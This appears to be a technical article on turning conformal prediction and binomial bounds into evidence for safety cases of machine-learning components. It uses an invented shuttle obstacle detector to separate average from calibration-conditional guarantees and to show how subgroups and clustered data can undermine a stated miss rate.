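# Conformal and Statistical Bounds as Evidence in AI Safety Cases

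## What a safety case is and why statistical bounds are proposed for it

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Some engineers call it an assurance case. The nuclear, rail and defence industries have written safety cases for decades, usually for people who can refuse to approve the system, such as a regulator, an independent assessor or sometimes a board of directors. Makers of self-driving vehicles now write them too, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

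Machine learning complicates safety cases because a component trained on examples will sometimes be wrong, so the argument for safety has to address how often. One proposal is to use a statistical bound, which is a ceiling on the error rate that engineers compute from test data and can support with a mathematical proof. Proving the bound is usually the easier step, since concluding from it that the system is safe takes much more argument.

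### Hazards, risk and the burden of proof

Safety engineers start from hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definitions: a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. On an oil platform, the gas is a hazard and a leak is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how often leaks happen and how severely they harm people nearby. Engineers remove the hazards they can and make harm from the others less likely or less severe. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, the usual test is whether that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the responsible person to stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

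For a long time regulators handled all this with rules. They published construction codes, and an operator claimed safety by following them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, traces the change of approach partly to disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash. The people involved had not been ignorant of safety, and standards existed. But the designers and operators had never shown that they had thought the hazards through systematically. Later standards put that burden on them. (The British nuclear industry got there earlier: Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety case regime to 1965.)

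Under Kelly's definition, a safety case should argue that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The writer has to name a tolerable level of risk, because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The writer also has to specify the context, because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place; Kelly illustrates this with the difficulty of arguing that a house brick is safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), likewise ties the definition to a given application and environment. Under that guidance, a project team begins the case at the concept stage and keeps developing it into service, so the case is supposed to change as the system and its surroundings do.

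### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim in a safety case is normally some version of "the system is acceptably safe". No single test can confirm or refute that, so engineers break it into sub-claims, each of which must hold for the claim above it to hold. They keep dividing until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each statement directly, and they attach that item at a point called an evidence node. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top claim.

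Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and reports that engineers often give hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives. He writes that an argument without evidence is unfounded and that evidence without an argument is unexplained. Statistical bounds are especially likely to be presented without an argument, because a theorem and a small percentage seem to need no explanation.

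Two notations are commonly used to draw the structure. Researchers at the University of York began the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN shows claims as "goals" in rectangles and evidence as "solutions" in circles. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which describes the step from a goal to the goals beneath it. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions. The second notation, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence* (CAE), comes from the London consultancy Adelard and uses the plainer terms in its title. A fuller version of CAE adds the "side claim", which states why the sub-claims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote CAE templates for autonomous systems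 with machine learning, admit that writers often omit side claims to save space, though a real case would need to state and justify them.

Kelly gives a small GSN argument about the control system of an industrial press. The top goal is that the control logic is free of faults. Two strategies support it, one to show that the logic meets every safety requirement and the other to show that it contains none of the identified software hazards. One of the five sub-goals under these strategies is that the press, once past its point of no return, can close unintentionally only if a component fails. Two solutions support that sub-goal directly: a fault-tree analysis (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce the event) and the results of tests aimed at the hazard.

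A reader can now challenge a specific point in the argument, such as whether the engineers identified all the software hazards. If they missed one, the second strategy fails however good the tests were. SCSC says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth. GSN also defines an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsupported. This matters a lot for statistics because every statistical bound comes with assumptions, and it is very easy to write them in an oval without justifying them.

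### Where machine learning strains the practice

The press controller is ordinary software, with a written specification and code that a reviewer can read. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how the functional-safety standard for road vehicles applies to software that has neither.

Their most basic objection concerns the specification. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely, so that they can check each stage of the design against the one before and trace it back to the hazards. With machine learning, training examples replace part of that specification, and a set of examples is always incomplete. Collecting more examples may not fix this. Nobody can write down necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian, which is a large part of why engineers use machine learning to detect pedestrians.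 Engineers can still write partial specifications. For instance, a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall will remove some false detections.

Trained components are also harder to inspect. The software part of the standard contains 75 development techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code. Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 by whether they carry over to a trained component. Some do, such as testing at boundary values, because they treat the component as a closed box. Others, such as walk-throughs, need adapting because reviewers cannot go through a neural network as they would a program. Some become meaningless, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

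A trained component almost always makes some errors, even on its test data, so its designers must assume that it will sometimes fail in use. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the conventional process prescribes a degree of rigour in development and relies on that rigour to keep errors acceptably rare, rather than setting out to measure error rates. This is harder to defend when the developers have measured an error rate above zero. Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could bring the rate low enough for the most demanding safety levels, and recommended backup measures such as redundant recognisers built on different models and different training sets.

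Standards have changed since 2017. ISO 21448, a newer road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise without any malfunction, allows engineers to derive performance targets for a single element, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that does not exist. Patel and Jung (2026) use such a target in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Showing that an element meets a numerical target requires numerical evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, conclude that assurance of machine learning components requires explicitly probabilistic claims. Their own claims concern the probability that the component misclassifies a random input drawn from its expected use. Aviation and rail have the same need, and *White Paper Machine Learning in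 Certified Systems* (2021) puts probabilistic assessment first in its list of seven main challenges.

Kaindl (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, sketched how a statistical bound might be used in a safety argument. Engineers would take a proven upper bound on the machine-learning component's classification error, use it to derive the probability of the hazard, and compare the result with the highest tolerable hazard rate. The paper sets out a vision and includes no worked safety case, but it correctly focuses on the probability of the hazard, to which the component's error rate is only one input.

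### What a distribution-free bound promises

Many statistical guarantees assume that the data follow a known shape, such as a bell curve, or are only approximate unless the sample is very large. A distribution-free bound assumes no particular shape, and it holds as stated for the number of cases the engineers have. Conformal prediction is the best-known family of methods that give such bounds. The predictor outputs a set or region of answers instead of a single answer, and the method guarantees the region's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true answer.

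In this invented example, an automated shuttle has a detector that outputs a region in which each obstacle should lie. A miss is an obstacle outside its region, and the engineers want a miss rate of at most 1% per encounter, which means coverage of at least 99%. Their calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training, holds 999 encounters recorded on 50 drives.

For each of the 999 encounters, they measure how far they would have had to widen the detector's region to cover the whole obstacle. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and widen every later region by the 990th. Suppose the shuttle's encounter with a new obstacle is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that reordering all 1,000 encounters would not change their joint probability. Then the new distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. A miss can happen only if it takes one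 of the last ten places, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

That reasoning does not depend on how the detector works. The engineers need only its outputs and the right answers, whether it is a neural network with a billion parameters or a supplier's sealed unit. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction for this reason, as a source of finite-sample guarantees for arbitrary black-box models. Such guarantees are attractive in a safety case because they provide a proven statement about the quantity reviewers are concerned about, even when the reviewers cannot interpret the component and its specification consists partly of examples. Bloomfield and colleagues include an appendix on the method in their templates.

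A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with much larger regions, and a shuttle cannot move if the obstacle region fills the whole road. Patel and Jung found a similar problem with detectors for LiDAR, a laser-ranging sensor. They used a related method that rejects uncertain detections until the share of wrong ones falls below a limit, and then applied the cut-off to new conditions. The cut-offs that met the limit there also rejected most of the correct detections. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the percentage alone whether the component is useful.

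### The shuttle's bare argument

Suppose that the engineers now write the shortest possible safety case:

- **Claim:** The shuttle is acceptably safe.
  - **Evidence node:** The detector misses at most 1%.

For this shuttle, "acceptably safe" means, among other things, that the collision hazard stays below one in a million per hour, and the shuttle meets two obstacles an hour. (These numbers are also invented.) The evidence may be good, but the case lacks every step between the evidence and the claim, and leaving those steps out can do harm. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that engineers will overestimate safety if their numerical argument ignores the quality of the test data or use outside the intended scope.

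A reviewer who wanted to get from the lower line to the upper one would have to ask at least the following.

1. What exactly does "misses at most 1%" mean? It could describe an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, or a ceiling that holds for the detector they actually built, with some stated confidence level.
2. What has to be true of the data? Encounters on one drive share a street and the weather, so the engineers may have something much closer to 50 independent units than to 999.
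3. Does the bound hold in rain, or at night, or for children? An average can hide a bad subgroup, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that coverage overall does not imply coverage for each subgroup, and that the guarantees can fail when the data change.
4. How does 1% per encounter compare with an integrity target, the failure probability or level of rigour that a standard demands? A 99% coverage and a 99% confidence level look alike on the page, and neither is a failure rate per hour.
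5. How often does a miss lead to a collision? At two obstacles an hour, a 1% miss rate allows one miss every 50 hours on average, and the hazard target is one in a million per hour.
6. What else would the rules for cars, aircraft or trains require before an assessor accepted the number?
7. What specific reasons are there to doubt the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim? Somebody may have labelled the obstacles wrongly, for example.
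8. How confident should anyone be in the argument as a whole, given whatever doubts remain?
9. What happens to the 1% once the shuttle is in service, when the route changes or the engineers retrain the detector?

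## Choosing a bound and stating the claim it supports

"The detector misses at most 1%" can be a claim about an average over calibration sets or about the one detector that the engineers built, and the two claims require different statistical methods. Some methods can bound the expected loss from errors instead of their frequency. The engineers should decide which claim the safety case needs before they pick a method, because changing the wording slightly afterwards can make a proven statement false.

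The invented shuttle is enough to compare them. Suppose for now that its 999 calibration encounters are independent draws from a single population.

### The average guarantee of split conformal prediction

Widening every region by the 990th sorted distance, as the shuttle engineers did, is split conformal prediction, so named because it splits the calibration data from the training data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the general procedure:

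1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y fits badly with the input x. For the shuttle, the score is the distance by which the region would have to grow to cover the whole obstacle.
2. Compute the scores of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort them and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the target miss rate.
4. For a new input x, output every answer y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

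With n = 999 and α = 0.01, k is 990. If k exceeds n, no such score exists, and the method has to output a region that contains everything. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that avoiding this requires a calibration set of size n ≥ (1 − α)/α, or at least 99 encounters for a 1% target.

The proof is the shuttle's ranking argument in general form. Add the new case's score to the n calibration scores and sort all n + 1 together, assuming no ties. The detector misses when the new score is larger than q. In that case at least k calibration scores are smaller than the new one, so the new score is in place k + 1 or later. The converse also holds, since a new score in place k + 1 or later has at least k calibration scores below it and must exceed q. A miss is therefore the same event as a rank above k. Exchangeability makes every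 rank from 1 to n + 1 equally likely, so

P(miss) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For the shuttle this is exactly 1%. Ties can only raise coverage, because the region includes answers whose score equals q. Without ties, coverage exceeds its target by less than 1/(n + 1), which here is a tenth of a percentage point.

The engineers may now write:

> Averaged over calibration sets of 999 encounters and over new encounters, the probability of a miss is at most 1%.

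### The miss rate of the detector actually built

But the engineers drew only one calibration set, and the shuttle may run for years on the threshold they took from it. If that set happened to contain few difficult encounters, the 990th distance will be too small for as long as the shuttle uses it. Statisticians call the average guarantee "marginal" and a guarantee about the finished detector "calibration-conditional".

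When draws are independent and scores have no ties, the finished detector's coverage follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. This is because each calibration score's percentile in the true population of scores is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of these percentiles. With k = 990 and n = 999, the average coverage is 99%, but the miss rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds about 1.6% for 5% of them. Engineers who report a miss rate of at most 1% for their own detector therefore have only about a 54% chance of being right.

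Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, examined this problem in December 2025 for models that stand in for expensive engineering simulations. With 100 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%, they found that around 46% of predictors cover less than 90%, and around 10% cover less than 86%. Their remedy is to fix a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level first. They then use the beta distribution to find the smallest k that achieves both:

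P(Beta(k, n − k + 1) < 1 − α) ≤ δ,

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 100 cases, a 90% minimum and 95% confidence, that means using the 96th score instead of the 91st. The regions get wider, and the authors acknowledge that they may become too wide to be informative. With large calibration sets the two rules give nearly the same threshold.

The shuttle engineers need the 995th score. The 994th would give them about 93% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, and the 995th gives about 97%. They may then write:

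> With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, this detector's miss rate is at most 1%.

Most readers probably thought the 990th score supported this claim. Using the 995th distance instead could require a few centimetres or several metres more road, depending on the data.

Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but according to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a claim about the finished predictor needs the stronger assumption of independent draws, because the sorted scores have to be close to their true percentiles. For example, encounters drawn in random order and without replacement from a fixed set of 1,000 are exchangeable, but once the engineers have seen 999 of them, the last one is certain, and the probability of a miss on it is either 0 or 1.

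The choice of formula also matters. Lindemann and colleagues describe a simple method based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. The method raises the ordinary procedure's coverage target by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For the shuttle, this adds 3.9 percentage points to 99%, and the method fails because no region can cover 102.9% of obstacles. Their sharper correction for small miss rates adds 1.4 points, so it fails too. The beta calculation succeeds with the same 999 encounters.

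### Bounding a cost instead of a miss rate

The shuttle's definition of a miss treats a pedestrian with one foot outside the region like a pedestrian who is wholly outside it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace the yes-or-no miss with a loss, which is any number that measures how bad an error is. Let λ be the size setting of the region and R(λ) the average loss over the calibration set. The loss must never exceed some maximum B, it must never rise as λ grows, and at the largest setting it must be no more than α. The engineers then choose the smallest λ for which

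(n · R(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on a new case is at most α.

To see why, suppose the engineers could also see the new case's losses and chose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. Exchangeability makes the new case a random pick from the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α. In practice the engineers cannot see the new loss, so they assume it is B. This gives the same λ or a larger one, and a larger λ never increases the loss.

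If the shuttle's loss is the share of the obstacle outside the region, then B = 1 and the losses on the 999 encounters may add up to at most 9. (If the loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule permits nine misses, which gives the 990th score again.) The claim becomes:

> Averaged over calibration sets and new encounters, the expected share of an obstacle left outside its region is at most 1%.

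A detector could satisfy the same bound on the average fraction of an obstacle missed by missing one obstacle in a hundred completely, or by missing a tenth of one obstacle in ten. These failures pose very different risks to a person in the road. The loss therefore has to reflect the harm, and the safety case must include an argument that it does.

The guarantee again holds only on average. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold for outlining gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. They tested the threshold on 781 other images and repeated the process over 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean share missed was 9.87%, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many of the individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

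The condition that the loss never rises with λ can easily fail, for example if the shuttle engineers also count unnecessary braking as a loss. Wider regions reduce misses but cause more braking, and the risk-control paper proves that the rule can then give an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. The paper fixes this by replacing each encounter's loss with its worst loss at that setting or any larger one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction only to the average loss, which inflates the losses less but gives a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data. With 999 encounters, the engineers would need to correct each loss separately. Even that may not help if the largest region makes the shuttle brake at every encounter, because the loss from that braking then counts against every smaller setting too.

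### Confidence when there are many settings

Earlier methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets, controlled risk with high probability instead of on average. For each setting λ, the engineers compute an upper confidence bound U(λ), which lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. They choose the smallest λ for which U is below α at that setting and at every larger one. The true risk at the chosen setting is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

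It may seem that looking at so many settings should cost something. It doesn't here, because the true risk only falls as λ grows, so it crosses α at a single point. The engineers can end up with a setting that is too risky only if U was wrong around that crossing, and this has probability at most δ. For plain misses and an exact binomial U, at most four of the 999 encounters may be misses, which brings the shuttle back to the 995th score. With a general loss, the claim is:

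> With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, this detector's expected loss per encounter is at most 1%.

Learn then Test drops the requirement that risk falls with λ. Suppose the shuttle engineers are considering ten combinations of region size and detection threshold, and have listed them before looking at the calibration data. For each one they test the hypothesis that its miss rate is above α. The p-value is the probability of seeing m misses or fewer, where m is the number they observed, if the true rate were exactly α:

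p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m).

They keep a combination only if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of combinations. Dividing by N (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of even one false acceptance below δ. They could instead test the combinations in a fixed order at the full level δ and stop at the first one that fails. Either way they may write:

> With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, every combination we kept, including the one we installed, has a miss rate of at most 1%.

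They can then install whichever passing combination brakes least often. Testing several combinations means each must meet a stricter limit. A single combination tested alone passes with up to four misses in 999 encounters, but with ten combinations and the Bonferroni correction, each may have at most two.

### Testing a finished detector

All these methods use the calibration data to choose a setting. If the engineers have already frozen the detector, they can simply run it on n fresh, independent encounters and count the misses. The exact binomial bound, or Clopper–Pearson bound, is the miss rate p at which a count of m or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

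Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. If the true miss rate were higher than this p, a count as low as m would be rarer than δ. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues prefer this bound for checking coverage on a finite test set, since the usual approximation is unreliable when coverage is close to 100%.

Four misses in 999 fresh encounters would give the shuttle engineers a bound of about 0.9% at 95% confidence, and they could write:

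> With 95% confidence over the draw of the test set, this detector's miss rate is at most 0.9%.

Five misses would give about 1.05%, which is over the target.

With no misses at all, the formula becomes simple enough to solve by hand. If the true miss rate is p, the probability that n independent encounters contain no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this to be at most δ, so they take logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ and get n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

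n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is −2.996/−0.01005, or about 298.1, so the engineers need 299 encounters without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the number to 473, and allowing four raises it to 913. They have to fix the number of encounters in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the calculation.

A conformal threshold also needs at least 299 calibration encounters to give 95% confidence in a miss rate of at most 1%, compared with 99 for the average guarantee. With exactly 299, the engineers have to use the largest score as the threshold, so none of their calibration encounters falls outside its widened region.

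### Two experiments on missed warnings

This difference in data matters most when the relevant cases are dangerous ones, which are hard to collect. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for building warning systems that provably miss few unsafe situations. The method uses only unsafe examples for calibration. A model predicts how safe a new situation will turn out to be, and the system gives no warning only if that prediction is safer than the predictions for nearly all the unsafe examples. With M unsafe examples and a setting ε, the probability of no warning in an unsafe situation is at most ε + 1/(M + 1).

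The driver-alert experiment used recorded traffic from two public datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, and an existing program that predicts where road users will go. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user came too close, with more weight on those in the car's path. Trajectories within a recorded scene are correlated, so the experiment used one random trajectory from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples in nuScenes and about 50 in Lyft. Over 100 random splits, the average rate of missed warnings stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

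In the second experiment, the system had to warn when a robot's grasp of an object would fail. With ε = 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms on 11% of the good grasps. With ε = 10%, it missed 10% of the failures and gave false alarms on 4% of the good grasps. When the researchers replaced the prediction with random numbers, the bound on missed warnings still held, but the system gave false alarms on 90–95% of the good grasps. A reviewer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate along with the bound.

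Luo and colleagues argue that their guarantee needs a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε, while standard analysis needs 1/ε². This overstates the gap, because the 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, Hoeffding requires about 600 unsafe examples even if the system catches every one. The zero-failure formula requires 59, and the average guarantee becomes possible with about 20. Luo and colleagues are right that 30 successes out of 30 cannot establish a 5% limit with high confidence. But a claim about the finished system needs about three times as many unsafe examples as the average guarantee, and a safety case can often supply that many.

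They also report that the rate of missed warnings varied little between splits of the Lyft data, but the variance of 0.0019 at ε = 4% is a standard deviation of more than four percentage points around a target of four. Some of this spread must come from small test sets, and the rest is variation between calibration sets, which an average guarantee permits. They note that an average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, better than a company with a large fleet, for which several correlated failures could be serious.

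### The dangerous subgroup

A more serious objection, which applies even to the claim with 95% confidence, is that the miss rate can be much higher in some conditions than it is overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the shuttle's encounters happen at dusk, and that the detector misses 15% of obstacles at dusk and 0.26% at other times. The overall miss rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.26%, which is just under 1%, so the claim is true. But at two obstacles an hour, the shuttle misses an obstacle at dusk about once every 67 hours of operation, and a passenger who rides only at dusk faces fifteen times the claimed 1% miss rate.

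People often misread this. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty. They compare this mistake to the common belief that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth in a particular case.

Engineers can fix the problem for groups they name in advance by computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration scores. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves, assuming only exchangeability, that the miss rate within every group is then at most α, again on average over calibration sets.

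A separate threshold for dusk requires more data. Only about 50 of the shuttle's 999 encounters would be at dusk. A 1% guarantee needs at least 99, so the dusk threshold would be infinite and the region would fill the whole scene. To collect 99 dusk encounters at the natural rate, the engineers would need about 2,000 encounters in all, and about 6,000 to collect the 299 that 95% confidence requires. They would need fewer in all if they deliberately drove at dusk. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues point out that dividing even a large dataset into regions can leave some with small calibration sets.

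Dusk is also a convenient group because the shuttle can use its clock to decide when to apply the dusk threshold. A separate threshold for children would require the shuttle to recognise a child before choosing the region. The engineers could avoid this by applying the strictest group's threshold to every obstacle, but this would widen the regions for all the other groups.

When inputs vary continuously, as camera images effectively do, no distribution-free method can give a useful guarantee for every single input, the kind that would protect every subgroup. The textbook's proof goes roughly as follows. Any source of data can be altered slightly so that, with some tiny probability, it produces one particular input x, always with the same answer y. A calibration set of ordinary size will almost certainly contain no such case, so the method behaves as before. But a distribution-free guarantee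 must also hold for the altered source, so the region at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. Since y could have been anything, the region must contain each possible answer with that probability. If the answer is a number, the region therefore has infinite length on average.

Engineers can get a guarantee for each input by making stronger assumptions. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik et al., 2025) combines an estimate of the noise in the data with an estimate of uncertainty about the model itself, so that intervals widen where either is large. Across 17 datasets, its intervals improved on those of two simpler methods by 28.3% and 17.5% on average, while overall coverage stayed on target. But its guarantee for each input holds only as the datasets grow without limit, and only if the underlying models converge to the truth. That convergence may be reasonable to assume, but the safety case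 has to justify it.

The practical course for a safety case is to make a separate claim for each important group from the hazard analysis. If the engineers want 95% confidence in all of these together, they have to divide the remaining 5% among the claims, which requires even more data.

### Wording the claim

A reviewer needs six items to know what the engineers have claimed. They fit into one sentence:

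> For [population], the [quantity] per [unit] of [model version] is at most [bound], with [confidence level] over the draw of [the data].

| Item | What the engineers should write | Shuttle (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The exact event or loss that they bound | Miss rate, where a miss is any part of an obstacle outside its region |
| Population | The cases that the data represent, including any subgroup | Obstacles on the town route, by day, in dry weather |
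| Unit | What counts as one trial | One encounter |
| Bound | The number, as an upper limit | 1% |
| Confidence level | The level and the draw it refers to, or "average over calibration sets" if there is none | 95%, over the draw of 999 calibration encounters |
| Model version | The trained model and every setting that affects its output | Detector 3.2, regions widened by the 995th distance |

For the shuttle, the full claim is:

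> When detector 3.2's regions are widened by the 995th smallest calibration distance, its miss rate per encounter is at most 1% for obstacles on the town route by day in dry weather. This bound holds with 95% confidence over the draw of 999 independent calibration encounters.

The word "independent" is the most doubtful one in that sentence, since the engineers recorded all 999 encounters on only 50 drives.

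## Writing the bound's assumptions as sub-claims

Every bound in the shuttle's safety case is proved under certain conditions, so the bound is no more credible than the engineers' reasons for believing that those conditions hold. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, argue that assumptions about data should be claims with their own evidence, because correlated data, biased collection or wrong labels can make those assumptions false.

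The shuttle engineers need seven sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that supports it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration encounters and encounters in service are exchangeable | A plan that picks drives at random from the planned service; comparison with pilot data | Misses become more common in service although the detector has not changed |
| The units that the engineers counted are independent | A record of which drive each encounter came from | Misses come in bursts on a few drives |
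| The data represent the operational domain, including how often each condition occurs | A domain description, a coverage table, and timetable and weather records | Dusk makes up 5% of the data and 10% of the service |
| The labels are correct | A second labelling of a random sample | A labelled outline omits a pedestrian's arm, and the detector gets credit for covering the outline |
| Nobody used the calibration data for training or tuning | Access logs; a split of the data by drive | The miss rate on fresh drives is well above the calibration result |
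| The installed model, sensor and preprocessing are the ones that the engineers calibrated | Version records; a replay of the recordings on the shuttle's computer | Scores shift after someone compresses the model or changes a lens |
| The shuttle detects when it is outside its domain | Tests of the position, clock and rain checks; an estimate of how often it leaves | It drives on into snow with a threshold from dry weather |

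Some of these sub-claims overlap. Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A tutorial on conformal prediction*), so data with the wrong mix of conditions would also break exchangeability. But showing that the mix is right takes different evidence, and a reviewer will find a problem with it more easily if the mix has its own sub-claim.

### Why no data set can prove exchangeability

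Exchangeability means that every ordering of the encounters is equally likely. The engineers cannot confirm this from the one ordering they observe, because any ordering is compatible with the assumption and some of the encounters it covers have not happened yet. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, calls exchangeability an intuitive concept that can be hard to verify rigorously.

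The engineers can find evidence against exchangeability, though. One tool is a betting scheme called the conformal test martingale. Each new encounter gets a p-value from the rank of its score among the earlier scores. If exchangeability holds, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The engineers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet at fair odds that the p-values are not uniform. Under exchangeability, the probability that their money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so large winnings are evidence against exchangeability.

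Small winnings are only weak evidence that the data haven't changed. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a change that no such bet can detect, because the p-values stay uniform after it. If the engineers bet on the same score that sets their threshold, such a change would not alter the overall miss rate, since a miss is an encounter with a low p-value. But the system could miss more children and fewer adults.

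Another option is a two-sample test, which compares the calibration encounters with a batch from a pilot service. Kuchibhotla reviews rank tests that do this and control their false-alarm rate without assuming any particular distribution. But such tests can miss shifts that matter. The invented detector misses 15% of obstacles at dusk and 0.26% at other times. If dusk makes up 10% of encounters in service instead of 5%, the overall miss rate rises from just under 1% to 1.7%. With 100 pilot encounters, an ordinary test at the 5% level would fail to detect the extra dusk encounters almost half the time. Engineers who report that their data passed should therefore also report how large a difference would have to be for the test to detect it reliably.

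The sampling plan is much stronger evidence. If the engineers draw the dates, start times and routes of their recording drives at random from the timetable that the shuttle will run, random selection makes those drives exchangeable with others in the timetable, whatever the results look like. The engineers still have to argue that next year will resemble this one. They also need a log of cancelled drives, because if safety drivers stay at home in heavy rain, the sample will underrepresent those conditions.

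### Fifty drives are not 999 encounters

Choosing drives at random does not make the encounters within a drive independent. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, note that exchangeability fails when groups of observations come from distinct distributions, for example when a medical database holds several observations on each patient. The shuttle's encounters are grouped by drive in the same way.

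As an extreme case, suppose condensation makes the detector miss every obstacle on 2% of drives, and it misses none on the rest. The true miss rate is 2%. The chance that none of the 50 recorded drives is affected is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The engineers would then see 999 encounters without a miss, and the binomial formula would give them a bound of 0.3% at "95% confidence". The bound therefore falls below the true miss rate 36% of the time, when it is supposed to do so at most 5% of the time.

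Survey statisticians have a standard way to estimate how much information such data contain. Let σ² be the variance of one encounter's outcome (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise), m the number of encounters per drive, and ρ the correlation between two encounters on the same drive. The number of misses on one drive has variance mσ² from the single encounters plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. If the drives are independent, the average over all n encounters then has variance

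(σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

An average of independent encounters would have the same variance if there were only

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective sample size. It equals n when ρ is 0, and the number of drives when ρ is 1. The shuttle has n = 999 and m of about 20, and with an invented within-drive correlation of 0.5 the result is 999/10.5, or about 95 effective encounters. That is fewer than the 299 that a 1% claim needs at 95% confidence, and fewer even than the 99 that the average guarantee needs.

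Putting the effective sample size of 95 into the earlier formulas does not give an exact guarantee, because that number is an approximation that matches only a variance. The binomial bound depends on the probability of every possible count of misses, and the conformal guarantee depends on every rank being equally likely. Matching the variance does not make the binomial probabilities correct or the ranks equally likely. The engineers would also have to estimate ρ, and a detector with a 1% miss rate gives them only about ten misses to estimate it from. The effective-sample-size formula is still useful for planning and for exposing the problem.

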